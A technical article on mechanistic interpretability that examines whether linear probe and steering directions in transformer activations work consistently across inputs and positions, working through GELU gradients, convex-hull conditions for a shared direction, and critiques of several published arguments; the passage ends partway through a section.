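# Whether linear directions in neural activations predict outputs consistently across inputs and positions

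## What it means for a direction to predict an output

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer into an output. Interpretability researchers, who study how this happens, often treat the activation at one place in the network as a point in a space of many dimensions. They then look for directions in that space that correspond to something a person can name, such as the text being in French or the next word being "queen". They either measure how far an activation extends along a direction, as a reading of the property, or add the direction to the activation while the network runs and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Both practices usually assume that a direction found on some inputs will have the same meaning and effect on others. Whether it does depends on the network's arithmetic and on how many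 other inputs the claim covers.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. An embedding step gives each token a vector. The network then keeps one running vector per position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. This vector may have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

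Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. It forms a weighted mix of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, with weights that depend on the text, and adds a linear function of that mix to the residual stream. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each entry through a fixed curve such as GELU, whose slope varies with its input, and multiplies by a second matrix. A normalisation step before each part rescales the vector to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues fold that step into the neighbouring matrices "up to a variable scaling", where the scaling factor differs from one activation to the next.

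The last part of the model is the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its vector with the final activation. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Suppose that the final activation, after the last normalisation, had only three entries, and that after the words "Long live the" it were (2, 1, −1). Let the unembedding vector of "king" be (2, 0, 1) and that of "queen" be (1, 1, 1). Multiplying each vector by the activation entry by entry and summing gives "king" a logit of 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 and "queen" a logit of 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The difference of the two unembedding vectors, queen minus king, is (−1, 1, 0). Its inner product with the activation is −1, so the logit of "king" is higher by one, which makes "king" about 2.7 times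 as likely as "queen". Adding (−1, 1, 0) to the activation gives (1, 2, −1), which changes the inner product to +1, so "queen" now has the higher logit.

The addition raised the reading by 2, and would have done so from any starting activation, because the inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products. At this last step, then, adding a direction changes the gap between two logits by the same amount for every input. If a nonlinear function comes between the addition and the reading, the effect is no longer guaranteed to be constant, although it may still be nearly constant in practice.

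The reading part of the example is called linear probing. A researcher collects activations with known labels and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the inner product of w with the activation, plus b, predicts the label. The adding part is called steering. The researcher chooses a vector and a strength and adds their product to the activation while the model runs.

### The linear representation hypothesis

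The idea that such directions exist predates transformers. In word embeddings of the early 2010s, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly matched the difference between "man" and "woman". The name "linear representation hypothesis" spread after *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made the general claim that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

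That sentence is vague about how many features it covers. In the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form, in which some of the features a network uses are linear directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding many linear features is no evidence that the network uses nothing else. In a later review of the essay, Smith wished the title had said "is wrong", at least for the version in which every direction also has one meaning that a person can understand.

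*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, gives a well-known counterexample to the strong form. It found that language models place days of the week and months of the year around a circle, and that moving the hidden state along the circle predictably changes the model's answers to modular addition problems. A single direction can't do this. How much this weakens the hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, one of the hypothesis's originators, conceded that the 2022 wording had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, and kept only the second. Features behave linearly in this sense if they combine by addition and a longer vector means a more intense feature. A circle can satisfy both conditions, and any single point on it, such as "Tuesday",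 still corresponds to a direction.

Neither form settles whether a direction keeps its meaning from one input to the next, because "all" and "some" in these definitions refer to features, not inputs. Smith comes closest to this question when objecting to labelling a direction once for all inputs, based on the texts that activate it most. In small Pythia models, Smith had found directions that seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural within one grammatical circuit, but many of them seemed to represent something more specific on the texts that activated them most. If a direction's meaning is its use in the network, as the essay holds, there is no particular reason to expect that use to be the same on every input.

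### Three notions of a linear representation

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that researchers had been using "linear representation" for three different things:

- Subspace: the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe predicts the value of the concept.
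- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Veitch points out in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that the three notions are not obviously connected. The paper proves a connection for the final activation. For measurement, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal the inner product of the final activation with the difference of the two unembedding vectors, as in the toy example. If the differences for all male–female pairs point the same way, one direction yields the log-odds for every pair in any context, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. The intervention theorem likewise holds for any starting activation. Adding the right vector raises the odds of the target word over its partner without changing the odds for "causally separable" concepts, meaning those that can vary independently of the target, as language can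 vary independently of gender.

For a fixed pair of words, one direction works in every context because of how logits are defined, so this would be true even of a network with random weights. The claim that different pairs share a direction is an empirical one about trained networks, and Park and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between paired words aligned with the concept's average direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The alignment was noisy, so the premise of the theorems holds only approximately.

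The steering results fit the theory. After "Long live the", the most likely word was "king" without intervention and "queen" from a strength of 0.2, and by 0.4 "king" had dropped out of the top five. The theorem does not guarantee that "queen" will become the most likely word, because it covers only the relative odds of the two words in a pair, and a third word could overtake both. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) restates the definition with explicit quantifiers, requiring the direction to raise the probability of the attribute for all context embeddings and all positive step sizes, and to leave every causally separable attribute unchanged. This version is stronger because it is not restricted to a pair. Park and colleagues do not address intermediate layers, where most probing and steering takes place.

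The toy example also simplified matters by using the same vector to read and to steer. If we multiply the first entry of every activation by ten and divide the first entry of every unembedding vector by ten, all the logits stay the same, so the model behaves identically. But the reading direction becomes (−0.1, 1, 0) and the steering vector becomes (−10, 1, 0), so their cosine similarity falls from 1 to about 0.2. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes more generally that probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, although they are stored in the same format. Comparing them, or using one as the other, requires a choice of inner product.

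Park and colleagues use what they call a causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They multiply the reading direction by the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors and steer with the result. More than one inner product meets the orthogonality requirement, and they say they have no principle for choosing among them. Their heatmap of nearly orthogonal concepts is also weaker support for their choice than it looks. Yao and colleagues cite an objection by Golechha and co-workers that near-orthogonality arises generically in high dimensions and that rescaling by the covariance can itself produce it. These problems don't undermine the steering results, but they do mean that a direction may fail as a probe or as a steering vector and still work in the other role.

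### Readable and used

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. The survey by Lee and colleagues mainly divides claims into those about formation and those about use. Formation concerns whether a feature becomes linearly readable on the path from input to activation, and use concerns whether the later computation, from activation to output, depends on that feature. A probe can support only a claim about formation. Supporting a claim about use requires an intervention, such as the movement along the circle of weekdays. Probes also pick up correlations. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could absorb some gender information and would still score well on similar text.

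Whether a feature can be read from activations depends on the decoder, and storing a feature linearly does not guarantee that a linear decoder can recover it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, distinguishes features that a network embeds linearly from features that a linear decoder can recover. Classical results on compressed sensing show that a fairly small number of neurons can store many features when few are active at once, provided the decoder can be non-linear.

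Lee and colleagues object to the weak form of the hypothesis for a different reason, which is that nobody can refute it. If someone shows that a feature is not a direction, a defender can reply that the hypothesis only covers "some" features. Lee and colleagues therefore propose tying each claim to a specific model, location in the network, feature and distribution of inputs, because all four affect the result. For example, probes on a network trained to play the board game Othello had 62–75% accuracy when they classified pieces as black or white, but 99% when they classified them as "mine" or "yours". GloVe word embeddings scored 75% on one set of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

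Their definition of formation then runs as follows. Fix the model, the location, the distribution D, a target value y(x) for each input x, a loss function and a tolerance ε. The network linearly represents the feature if there exist a matrix W and a vector b such that

average over x from D of loss(W · activation(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε.

To test whether the model uses the representation, the researcher also specifies an intervention on the activation. The model uses the representation over D if the intervention produces the corresponding change in output.

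The definition fixes W and b before averaging over inputs, so a single linear map must fit the whole distribution, but only on average. If the loss counts errors and ε is 0.05, the map can be wrong on every input in some class, as long as that class makes up less than 5% of D. The clause about use specifies neither an average nor a tolerance, so it leaves open whether the intervention must work on every input or only on most of them.

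### One direction for each input, or one for all

Take an output score, such as the gap between two logits, and ask whether adding a vector v to an activation raises it. There are three claims a researcher might be making:

1. Per-input: for every input there is some v that raises the score.
2. Average: there is some v that raises the score on average over a stated distribution.
3. Universal: there is some v that raises the score for every input in a stated set.

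The claim that each input has some direction that predicts its output is almost trivially true. Wherever the score has a non-zero gradient with respect to the activation, a small enough step along the gradient raises the score, and a researcher can use a different gradient for each input. The claim is just as weak when a direction is used to read the activation instead of changing it, because for any single non-zero activation and any target value, some vector w has exactly that inner product with the activation. A demonstration on one prompt therefore shows that a direction works on that prompt, but gives almost no evidence that it works on others.

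The average claim does fix v in advance, but it can hold even if the effect reverses on some inputs. Suppose that a unit step along v raises the score by 1.0 on questions and lowers it by 0.8 on statements. The average effect is +0.1 with equal numbers of each, but −0.08 with 40% questions and 60% statements, even though the network and the direction are the same. This is a simple case of distribution shift. A test of the average claim therefore has to specify the input distribution, use inputs that were not used to find v, and report how often the sign reverses as well as the mean effect.

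Held-out inputs matter more than usual because activations have so many dimensions. If a sample has fewer inputs than the activations have dimensions, and the score's gradients at those inputs are linearly independent, some direction will raise the score on every input for small enough steps. Finding it only requires solving a linear system with more unknowns than equations. A linear probe can likewise fit any labels on a sample this small if the sample's activations are linearly independent. A vector that works on all hundred prompts used to construct it may work on them for this reason alone.

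Talk of "the" direction for a concept tends to suggest the universal claim. A single reversal refutes that claim, but sampling cannot prove it over an unlimited set of inputs. If 300 random inputs show no reversal, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and the failures may all occur in one recognisable kind of text. Support for the claim has to come from a proof, as it does at the final activation, or from a deliberate search for counterexamples that finds none.

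A direction that predicts an output at one position may not predict it at another. A layer applies the same matrices at every position, but the activations differ, and Elhage and colleagues think that the residual stream at a token often devotes part of its space to information about other tokens. To show that a direction fitted and tested at the last token of a prompt also predicts the output at other positions, a researcher must test it there without refitting it. Refitting at each position tests only whether every position has some predictive direction of its own. Lee and colleagues observe that many recent probes pool activations from several positions. Such a probe can be accurate on the pooled activations but predict poorly at most of the individual positions.

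For steering, researchers need to state both the position where they add the vector and the position where the output appears, because attention carries the change forward to later tokens. They also need to choose how to weight positions when averaging over them. If every token counts equally, a few long documents can dominate the average, and a direction that fails near the start of most texts may still predict well on average.

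## How GELU affects whether a shared direction exists

A vector added to the residual stream one layer before the final activation also passes through an MLP, whose nonlinearity can shrink, enlarge or reverse the vector's effect depending on the input. For one MLP and one output, we can calculate this effect exactly, as well as the condition under which one direction works for every input in a set.

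### The gradient of one MLP output

Let x be the activation that enters the MLP at one token position. Let W1 and W2 be the MLP's two matrices, b the constants it adds before the nonlinearity, and u a vector that reads the output of interest, such as the difference between two unembedding vectors. The output is

f(x) = u · W2 GELU(W1 x + b).

Each row of W1 belongs to one neuron. Neuron i has the row w_i and receives the number z_i = w_i · x + b_i. Its weight in the output, a_i, is the i-th entry of W2ᵀu. The output is therefore a weighted sum over neurons, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

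f(x) = Σ a_i GELU(z_i)

∇f(x) = Σ a_i GELU′(z_i) w_i

The numbers a_i and the vectors w_i come from the network's weights and are the same for every text. The input enters only through the slopes GELU′(z_i), one number per neuron. If GELU were a straight line, the slopes would be constant and every input would have the same gradient. Unless it happened to be zero, that gradient would be a universal direction. (The formula treats u as fixed. If more layers lie between this MLP and the logits, u is itself a gradient that varies with the input.)

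Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined GELU(z) as zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. By the product rule the slope is

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + zφ(z),

where φ is the normal density, the bell curve. Some values:

| z | −3 | −1.41 | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU′(z) | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.01 |

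GELU's second derivative is φ(z)(2 − z²), which is zero at z = ±√2. The slope reaches its minimum of about −0.129 at z = −√2 and its maximum of about 1.129 at z = √2 (*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, 2026). The slope changes sign near z = −0.75, and below that point, raising a neuron's input slightly lowers its output.

The slope also satisfies GELU′(−z) = 1 − GELU′(z), a symmetry that *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses to derive the maximum slope. The slopes at z and −z therefore average one half, and GELU(z) equals z/2 plus a function that has the same value at z and −z. The z/2 term contributes the same gradient for every input, so only the symmetric function can make a direction work on one input and fail on another. If the values of every z_i are distributed symmetrically around zero, the slopes of the symmetric function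 average to zero and the mean gradient is ½W1ᵀW2ᵀu, half of what it would be if the MLP had no nonlinearity.

A small step along v changes the output at the rate

v · ∇f(x) = Σ a_i (w_i · v) GELU′(z_i),

a sum of slopes with fixed weights. One might hope to choose v so that all these weights are positive, in which case only the slightly negative slopes below −0.75 could cause a reversal. In most transformers this is out of reach. GPT-2 Small, for instance, has four times as many neurons in each MLP as entries in the residual stream, so v has too few dimensions to set the sign of every w_i · v at will. Some neurons then push the output up and others push it down, and which group prevails depends on the slopes.

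Far enough along v, every neuron with w_i · v > 0 has slope near 1 and every neuron with w_i · v < 0 has slope near 0. Far enough in the opposite direction, the slopes swap. If the sum of a_i(w_i · v) over either group is negative, moving along v lowers the output at some activation, which disproves the claim that v raises the output everywhere. However, the network may never produce that activation, so this test gives little information about real text.

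### An exact condition for finitely many inputs

Let g_1, …, g_n be the gradients of f at n activations, which may come from different texts, different positions or both. A small enough step in direction v raises the output at all of them if v · g_i > 0 for every i. A direction that meets this condition exists if and only if zero lies outside the convex hull of the gradients, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights.

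*Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for networks trained on several tasks at once, where each task has its own gradient and the aim is an update that improves every task. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) credits the existence result to Désidéri (2012). The proof holds regardless of where the gradients come from.

A shared direction exists exactly when zero lies outside the convex hull of the gradients. If v has a positive inner product with every gradient, it has a positive inner product with every weighted average of them, so no such average can be zero. Conversely, suppose zero is outside the hull, and let h be the point of the hull nearest to zero. If some gradient g_i had g_i · h < |h|², a small move from h towards g_i would reach a point of the hull even nearer to zero, which contradicts the choice of h. Hence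 g_i · h ≥ |h|² > 0 for every i, so h is a shared direction.

Suppose two inputs have gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 1). The direction (1, 4) has inner product 1 with both, so it raises the output at both inputs. But the mean gradient, (−1, 0.5), has inner product −1 with (1, 0), so a step along it lowers the output at the first input. The point of the gradients' convex hull nearest to zero is (1/17, 4/17), which points in the direction (1, 4).

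*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) illustrates the same failure of the mean and proposes update rules that avoid it. It also treats each training example as a separate objective, which is very close to looking for one direction that works on every input. In the example above, the mean fails because the second gradient is about three times as long as the first. Scaling both to length one would fix this, but only because there are just two gradients. If nine inputs have gradient (1, 0) and a tenth has (−3, 1), the mean of the scaled gradients lowers the output at the tenth input, while the direction (1, 4) raises it at all ten. Any method that averages gradients over a body of text can therefore produce a direction that fails on rare kinds of input.

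Zhao's proof also shows that moving along the shared direction h raises every output at a rate of at least |h| per unit distance, and that no other direction guarantees a higher rate. In the example, |h| is about 0.24, whereas moving along each input's own gradient would raise its output at a rate of 1.0 or 3.2, so a shared direction can exist but be too weak to matter.

Proving that no shared direction exists takes at most d + 1 inputs, where d is the number of entries in the activation, because any point in a convex hull is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of the points that span it. Two inputs are enough if their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. For an infinite set of inputs, a hull that stays some positive distance from zero guarantees a shared direction, but a hull that only misses zero does not.

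### One neuron, a cancelling pair and a product

The slopes of GELU can produce gradients on either side of the condition, as three very small networks show.

With a single neuron of positive output weight, every gradient is a multiple of the same vector w. The multiple is positive wherever z is above about −0.75, so w is a shared direction for all those inputs, although the size of its effect varies. Adding an input at z = −1, where the gradient points the opposite way, leaves no direction that works for the whole set. The reversal is weak, since it would take almost nine inputs at the most negative slope to offset one at the most positive, so w usually still raises the output on average even when it doesn't raise it for every input.

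Now give the network two neurons that receive x and −x, where x is a single number, and add their outputs:

f(x) = GELU(x) + GELU(−x).

In GELU(x) + GELU(−x), the linear parts x/2 and −x/2 cancel, leaving a symmetric function close to |x| for large x. Its slope is 2GELU′(x) − 1, which is about +1.17 at x = 1 and −1.17 at x = −1, and averages zero over any set of inputs symmetric around zero. A researcher who tested only positive inputs would find a direction that consistently raised the output.

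The third network takes two numbers, x and y, and multiplies them approximately:

GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y) ≈ √(2/π) · xy ≈ 0.80xy.

*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) derives the product formula from the first terms of GELU's expansion around zero, GELU(z) ≈ z/2 + 0.40z². The linear terms cancel in the difference, and so do x² and y², which leaves the cross term 2xy. (The printed proof doubles the coefficient of z², but the product formula is right.) The approximation is good only for small inputs, so a network can scale its inputs down before the nonlinearity and scale the result up afterwards.

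At x = 0 the slope in x is GELU′(y) − GELU′(0), which is about 1.08 − 0.50 = 0.58 for y = 1 and −0.08 − 0.50 = −0.58 for y = −1. The slope in y is zero at both points, so the two gradients are (0.58, 0) and (−0.58, 0). Zero lies halfway between them, so no direction in the plane raises the output at both inputs. This failure is more serious than the single neuron's because the reversal is as strong as the original effect. It also depends on a second feature, y, which a researcher studying x might not think to vary. If x stood for "the text is about money" and y for the presence of a negation, a test set without negations would not reveal the problem.

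Akyürek and colleagues also use the opposite trick, passing a value x through GELU almost unchanged by first adding a large constant N, since GELU(N + x) − N is very nearly x. The slope is already within about 1% of one at z = 3. The same architecture can therefore preserve a direction almost perfectly or reverse it, depending on its weights, and knowing that a model uses GELU doesn't tell us which it does. Their constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, so how nonlinear trained MLPs are has to be measured.

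### A readout that exists only after the layer

The product network creates a shared direction at its output that does not exist at its input. A linear probe on x and y cannot tell whether they have the same sign, even on just the four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The midpoint of the two same-sign points is the origin, and so is the midpoint of the two opposite-sign points. A line with one pair on each side would therefore need to have the origin on both sides, which is impossible.

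After the nonlinearity, GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y) equals 0.27 at both same-sign points and −0.68 at both opposite-sign points, so a threshold at zero separates the two pairs. If W2 writes this combination into the residual stream along some vector r, a later probe along r can classify all four inputs correctly as same-sign or opposite-sign, and adding r after the layer raises the probe's output by the same amount for each.

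A feature can have a direction on one side of an MLP and not on the other. Cirrincione (2026) argues in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* that the only thing a transformer needs its MLPs for is producing new feature directions nonlinearly. That is probably too strong, because attention weights also depend on the input, so multiplying them by the values is nonlinear too.

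*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the cancelling pair. It applies a nonlinearity to pairs of coordinates g and −g, where g is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. Each pair sums to zero before the nonlinearity, but afterwards the sum is large when g is far from zero in either direction, so a linear classifier can separate points near the plane g = 0 from points far from it. The same pair that left x without a shared direction therefore makes the size of x linearly readable. In the paper's reference example, its measure of how well a linear boundary can isolate one class rose from 0.6 to the maximum of 1 with each of ReLU, GELU and SiLU.

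They also looked for the effect in a vision transformer trained to sort images into 200 classes. In the first MLP of the fully trained model, their search found a boundary that perfectly separated one class from all the others for 7 classes before GELU and for 177 after it. From the third MLP onwards, it found such boundaries for 177 classes both before and after GELU. Each boundary found proves that the class is separable on the training images, but a failed search doesn't prove that no boundary exists. Part of the jump from 7 to 177 may therefore be because boundaries are easier to find after GELU.

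### Whether linear separability survives GELU

A nonlinearity can also destroy a readout. If a neuron has z = −3 and z = −0.75 for two inputs in one class and z = −0.3 for the other class, a threshold at −0.5 separates the classes. GELU maps these values to about −0.004, −0.170 and −0.115. The second class now lies between the two members of the first, so no single threshold separates them. Real MLPs have thousands of neurons, and the question is whether the others make up for such losses.

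*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines whether two kinds of input that are separated by a direction in the residual stream remain linearly separable after GELU, as one step in its argument that patching a subspace of activations can mislead researchers. Before GELU, the activations are multiplied by W1. Wei and colleagues prove that this preserves linear separability exactly if no two activations are mapped to the same point, and Makelov and colleagues found that W1 in GPT-2 Small has full rank. GELU then squeezes all negative values into a narrow band, which should make the classes harder to separate, but it acts on a space with four times as many dimensions, where separating boundaries are easier to find.

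They tested this in GPT-2 Small by measuring how well each layer preserves geometry. For each layer, they drew 250,000 sets of four token positions from a thousand texts. In each set, they took the difference between two activations and the difference between the other two, then computed the inner product of these differences before and after GELU. For the inner product after GELU, they used only the part of the activation that W2 ignores, because their argument depends on that part. A linear fit between the two inner products had an r² of about 0.8 or higher in every layer except the first.

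They then proved a lemma that if a layer multiplies all inner products between data points by the same positive constant, linearly separable classes remain separable. The proof uses the fact that the best separating direction is always a combination of differences between data points. The same combination of the transformed points gives a direction whose inner products with those points are the original ones times the constant, so it separates them too.

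The lemma doesn't quite apply to the measurement. It assumes exact proportionality, but an r² of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, which could put points near the boundary on the wrong side. The proof also applies the assumption to pairs of differences that share a data point, but both the stated assumption and the sampling use four distinct points.

Their direct tests are better evidence. First, they chose random directions in the residual stream and used linear regression on the activations after GELU to predict each token's component along each direction. On held-out data, the regressions explained 71% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across directions and layers. Second, they added or subtracted a random vector and trained a linear classifier to tell which they had done. Mean accuracy was 99.6% when the vector was a tenth as long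 as the activation, 87% at a hundredth, 83% at a thousandth and 69% at a ten-thousandth, compared with 50% for guessing. Most linear information seems to survive GELU in this small model, though with some loss. The argument that this also holds in larger models relies on analogy.

A direction that survives in this sense does not necessarily predict the output. In the cancelling pair, the two neurons hold GELU(x) and GELU(−x). By the symmetry of GELU, their difference is x, so a linear probe on the neurons can recover x exactly. But the network's output is their sum, for which x has no shared direction.

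### ReLU and gated units

ReLU outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is either 0 or 1. A single ReLU neuron therefore never reverses a direction's effect, a slight advantage over GELU. Combinations of two or three ReLU neurons still can. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, whose slope changes sign at zero, and ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) has slope +1 in x at (−0.1, 1) and −1 at (0.1, −1). The reversals that matter come from combining neurons with different weights, and GELU's dip below zero contributes little to them.

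GELU does change how the convex hull condition applies. A ReLU layer divides activation space into finitely many regions, and within each one the same neurons are on and the gradient is constant. The condition can therefore settle whether one direction is shared by all possible activations, except those on the boundaries between regions. GELU curves everywhere, so its gradient differs at almost every point. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, a 2022 paper, proposes the ReLU regions as the basic unit of interpretation, arguing that directions alone cannot describe how networks use their nonlinearities. This is a fair point about the sign of a direction's effect, because a ReLU layer is linear within a region. A given step has the same effect everywhere in that region, and the effect can reverse only in another one.

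Many recent language models, including the LLaMA-2 model that Park and colleagues studied, use gated units instead. Each unit multiplies two linear readings of the activation after passing one of them through a curve similar to GELU:

SiLU(q · x) (p · x).

Gated units include multiplication by design. If p and q are orthogonal and q · x is positive, a small step along q raises the unit's output when p · x is positive and lowers it when p · x is negative. One gated unit can therefore produce the reversal that requires three GELU neurons. A step along p has a more consistent effect, raising the output for every input with q · x above zero. The effect of a step along q also grows in proportion to p · x, whereas GELU's slope stays between −0.129 and 1.129.

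### The residual connection and normalisation

Because the residual stream adds the MLP's output to x, the output measured with u is u · x + f(x), with gradient u + ∇f(x). This shifts every gradient of f by u, so a shared direction exists if and only if −u lies outside the convex hull of the MLP's own gradients. If the MLP's gradient is shorter than u at every input, then u is a shared direction, because the MLP can never fully cancel the direct contribution.

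The residual connection makes the cancelling pair respond to x much more consistently. The output x + GELU(x) + GELU(−x) equals 2GELU(x), which rises with x wherever x is above −0.75. The residual connection also creates a shared direction for the product if the MLP writes the product along a vector r that it doesn't read. Adding r before the layer then raises the output for every input, because the residual connection carries r around the MLP. But this direction gives no information about the effect of x, which can still raise or lower the output depending on y.

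*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that in BERT and GPT-2 models, the residual connection and normalisation tend to weaken the changes that MLPs make. The paper measured how much each token contributes to an activation, but not whether a given direction keeps its sign.

Normalisation subtracts an activation's mean and divides by its standard deviation σ. To first order, this divides an added vector v by σ, removes the part of v that is the same in every entry, and removes most or all of the part that points along the centred activation. With hundreds of dimensions, a typical v has little in either of the removed parts, so its direction hardly changes. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) computed feature directions by following gradients backwards through a model, with and without normalisation, and the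 lowest cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.998. They also prove a bound for randomly chosen directions, which puts the average angle below about four degrees at GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. A vector chosen to lie along the activation is an exception, because normalisation cancels it.

Dividing by σ changes the strength of a direction but not its sign. Multiplying gradients by positive numbers never changes whether they have a shared direction, so this part of normalisation does not affect the hull condition. It does change the mean gradient, because activations with a small σ get more weight. It can also cause errors in a probe with a threshold, because it can reorder activations along a direction. For example, if two activations have readings of 3 and 4 and σ of 1 and 2, their readings become 3 and 2. Cirrincione shows that, under mild conditions, normalisation preserves the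 number of dimensions that a set of token vectors spans, but this does not prevent such reordering.

Dunefsky and Cohan replace each MLP with its first-order approximation at a chosen activation and take the resulting gradient as a feature direction. For the product network, choosing y = 1 or y = −1 would give opposite answers, so a direction obtained this way supports only a per-input claim.

### Small steps and large ones

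Everything so far concerns steps small enough for the slope to stay nearly constant, but steering usually takes larger steps. The effect of a step of size t along v is t times the average slope, v · ∇f, along the straight path from x to x + tv. Kobayashi and colleagues use this kind of average to divide an MLP's output exactly among its inputs, because applying the nonlinearity to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each term and adding the results.

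How far can the slope at the starting point be trusted? GELU's second derivative lies between about −0.11 and 0.80, so the error of the first-order estimate is at most

0.4 t² Σ |a_i| (w_i · v)².

As long as this bound is smaller than the estimate, the estimate has the right sign. For the product network at (0, 1), the bound guarantees the sign of the output change for steps in x up to about 0.7. This is cautious, because the change stays positive for a step of any size, but the estimated size can be far off. The slope predicts an increase of 1.17 for a step of 2, while the actual increase is 0.20. At (0, −1) the same step lowers the output by 0.95, so large steps still have opposite effects at the two inputs.

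In other networks, a direction that raises the output for small steps lowers it for large ones. For example, if a single neuron has output weight −1, a small increase in z raises the output at every input with z between −3 and −1, because GELU falls in that range. But moving an input from z = −1 to z = 1 lowers the output by 1.0, so the gradient can give the wrong sign for large steps.

The reverse also happens. The cancelling pair has no shared direction to first order, but a step of +4 raises its output from 0.68 to about 5.0 when x starts at 1, and from 0.68 to about 3.0 when x starts at −1. Any step more than twice as large as the largest |x| in the sample raises the output for every x in it. A steering vector can therefore have a consistent effect at high strength and an inconsistent one at low strength, even though the network computes the same function. The effect is consistent at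 high strength because the vector pushes all the activations out of their usual range and onto the same side of the curve.

As the strength t grows, x + tv points almost entirely along v regardless of x, so normalising it gives nearly the same result as normalising v alone. The MLP then receives nearly the same input for every text and produces nearly the same output. This raises the result for texts where the MLP's contribution was previously lower than this shared value and reduces it for texts where it was higher.

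## Arguments that architecture or training forces shared directions

GELU networks can preserve or reverse a direction, depending on their weights. Some researchers argue that trained transformers must still develop shared directions, either because parts of the architecture are linear or because training favours weights that produce them. If either argument held at every layer, a direction found on a few inputs would need much less testing on others.

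### Features read through linear maps

Some steps in a transformer are purely linear, including the unembedding and the fixed matrix that each attention head applies to the activations it reads. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) call these steps linear interfaces in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They argue that any feature read through one must lie in the same subspace in every context, and that this is why linear probes and steering vectors work.

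In their definitions, a context c is a token sequence with a position in it, and a feature f gives each context a value, such as the country a text is about. Let h(c) be the activation and W the interface's matrix. A feature is "communicable" if at least two contexts share a value and there is a vector φ such that

φ · W h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

where g turns the feature's values into numbers.

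The proof sets w = Wᵀφ, so the left-hand side becomes w · h(c). Two contexts with the same feature value then have the same inner product with w, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The proof splits each activation into a part that determines this inner product and a part perpendicular to w, and takes the span of the first parts as the invariant subspace. Any vector perpendicular to w can be moved from one part to the other, so the split isn't unique, contrary to the paper's claim. Requiring the first part to lie along w repairs the proof and makes the invariant subspace the line through w.

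A communicable feature is defined as one that a single φ reads correctly in every context. This definition already assumes a shared reading direction w, so the theorem adds almost nothing. The proof doesn't use attention, the residual stream or training, and would work equally well for a network with random weights. If the definition allowed a different φ for each context, the conclusion would no longer follow.

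The definition also needs to be corrected because it allows g to be constant, in which case φ = 0 makes every feature communicable. If g must assign different numbers to different values, the condition becomes very strict, since every text about France has to produce exactly the same reading. Probes on real models don't meet this condition, and the theorem doesn't cover a probe that is right on 95% of texts.

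The argument is more informative about attention. A head's matrix maps a given direction to the same output direction at every position, and the attention weights, which are never negative, only scale the result. The head therefore cannot use this matrix to reverse a feature in one text and preserve it in another. But the attention weights depend on the text, and Saurez and colleagues accept that features acting through them may not be invariant.

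### Using a word as its own direction

Saurez and colleagues use the theorem to derive what they call the Self-Reference Property. Under this property, running the model on the token "France" should give an activation that points along the France direction. Researchers could then use that direction in other texts without training a probe.

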